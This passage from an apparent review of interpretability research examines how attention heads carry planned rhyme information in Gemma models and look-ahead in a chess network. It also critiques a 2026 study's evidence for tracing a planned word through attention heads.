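A model with a small average myopia gap could still do important planning in rare cases, such as poems. A large gap would not show that the model had chosen any later word, because the gap can also come from preparing useful intermediate results, such as the sines in the artificial task.

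### The route through the attention heads

Once an intervention has shown that information at a position affects the output, attention weights can help identify the route that information takes. Li and colleagues worked in the opposite order in their study of preplan and anchor tokens, starting from attention maps and inferring planning from them.

Ma and Rui used attention weights to find out how information about the rhyme reached the line break in Gemma 3 27B. Replacing the output of any single head there had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how much attention each gave from the line break to the rhyme word. The top three had weights of about 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, while the next group had weights of 0.35 to 0.55.

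Replacing the outputs of those three heads together still had almost no effect. When the researchers also replaced the outputs of the next two heads, the new rhyme appeared in 46% of completions. Even attention weights close to 1 had not been enough to identify the whole mechanism.

That test replaced everything the five heads wrote at the line break, including information from positions other than the rhyme word. A stricter test, path patching, changed only the information that came from the rhyme word. The researchers ran the model on the line ending in "fright", with the vector at that word replaced by the one for "fear", and recorded what the five heads wrote at the line break. They then ran the model on the original line, changing only the five heads' outputs at the line break to the recorded ones.

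The new rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, about 90% of the 63% obtained by replacing the whole vector at the line break. Control sets of heads had no effect, and neither did replacing the outputs of feed-forward networks there. This is strong evidence that the five heads together carry the rhyme to the line break. The 90% figure is less certain because both rates come from the same five pairs of prompts.

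Maar and colleagues examined the next part of the route, from the end of the first line to the words of the second, in Gemma 2 9B. They steered the line break and looked for positions in the second line where the preferred continuation changed. They then removed the steering, but gave two attention heads the outputs they had produced under it. In one example, the model had to continue "And stood for years, enduring":

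| Condition | Logit of "sun and rain" minus logit of "every trick" |
|---|---|
| No steering | −2.60 |
| Two heads patched | 4.61 |
| Steering | 5.48 |

The comparison uses the first token of each phrase. Steering raised the difference by 8.08 and patching the two heads raised it by 7.21, so the heads accounted for 89% of the effect. In the other three examples, they accounted for 59% to 93%. Later feed-forward networks produced particular words from what the heads had copied.

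These heads attended to the last word and the line break with roughly constant weights throughout the second line. But they contributed significantly only at certain positions, usually near the end of the line. Their attention map shows where the information came from, but not when it affected the wording.

Gemma 3 27B can also plan a rhyme by more than one route. When Maar and colleagues blocked all later attention to either the last word or the line break, the model could still plan the rhyme well. It did badly only when they blocked both, although its lines led to the rhyme most reliably when they blocked neither.

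Some of the clearest evidence that attention carries information about the future comes from a chess program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, whose transformer treats each square of the board much as a language model treats a token. In positions where the right current move depends on a later one, some attention heads moved information from the square where the player's next move would end to the square where the current move would end. Blocking this attention made the network less likely to choose the right current move, so the connection affected the decision.

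The chess network receives the whole board, so the square of a future move already has a position in the input. A language model with a causal mask has no position for a word it has not yet written. The chess result therefore shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead, but not that language models do so in the same way.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to trace a planned word through the heads of a small language model. The paper also tried to replicate the Haiku result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one Gemma example, the third line of a poem ended in "about" and the prompt included the fourth line up to its last word. Suppressing the features for "-out" words and injecting one for "around" raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 0.457. The intervention worked at only one position, as in Haiku.

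In a correction in July 2026, however, Jacopin explained that this position was the final token of the prompt, not the line break, and that the line break had no causal role in these models. The injection therefore changed the next word, with no words in between for a plan to shape. The result is also less surprising than it looks, because Jacopin had selected features that directly promote particular words.

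Jacopin also found that steering vectors changed the rhyme less than 0.5% of the time in Gemma 2 2B, whereas Maar and colleagues' vectors worked in every model they tested. The steering position probably matters, since Maar and colleagues steered at the end of the first line, while Jacopin steered just before the final word, after the model had read almost the whole poem.

To find the route, Jacopin compared the attention of all 208 heads in Gemma with and without the intervention. The largest change was in L21:H5 (layer 21, head 5), whose weight on the effective position fell by 0.046. The weight of L20:H6 rose by 0.027. Jacopin interprets this as the first head dropping the original rhyme while the second picks up the injected word.

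This evidence is much weaker than the patching results from the larger Gemma models. It comes from one prompt for each of two transcoders, and the change in L21:H5 was only 0.009 with the second. If the effective position is the final token, it also seems to be the position that produces the next word. These weights would then measure that position's attention to itself, and no information would have to move between positions.

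Another problem is that Jacopin places the injected feature in layer 22, but both heads are in earlier layers, so the injection should not affect them. Suppressing the original rhyme might explain most of the change, since L21:H5 shifted only 0.0035 when Jacopin injected the new word without suppressing the original. Showing that L21:H5 carries the word would require replacing the head's output and checking whether the model's choice changes, as Maar and colleagues did with their two heads.
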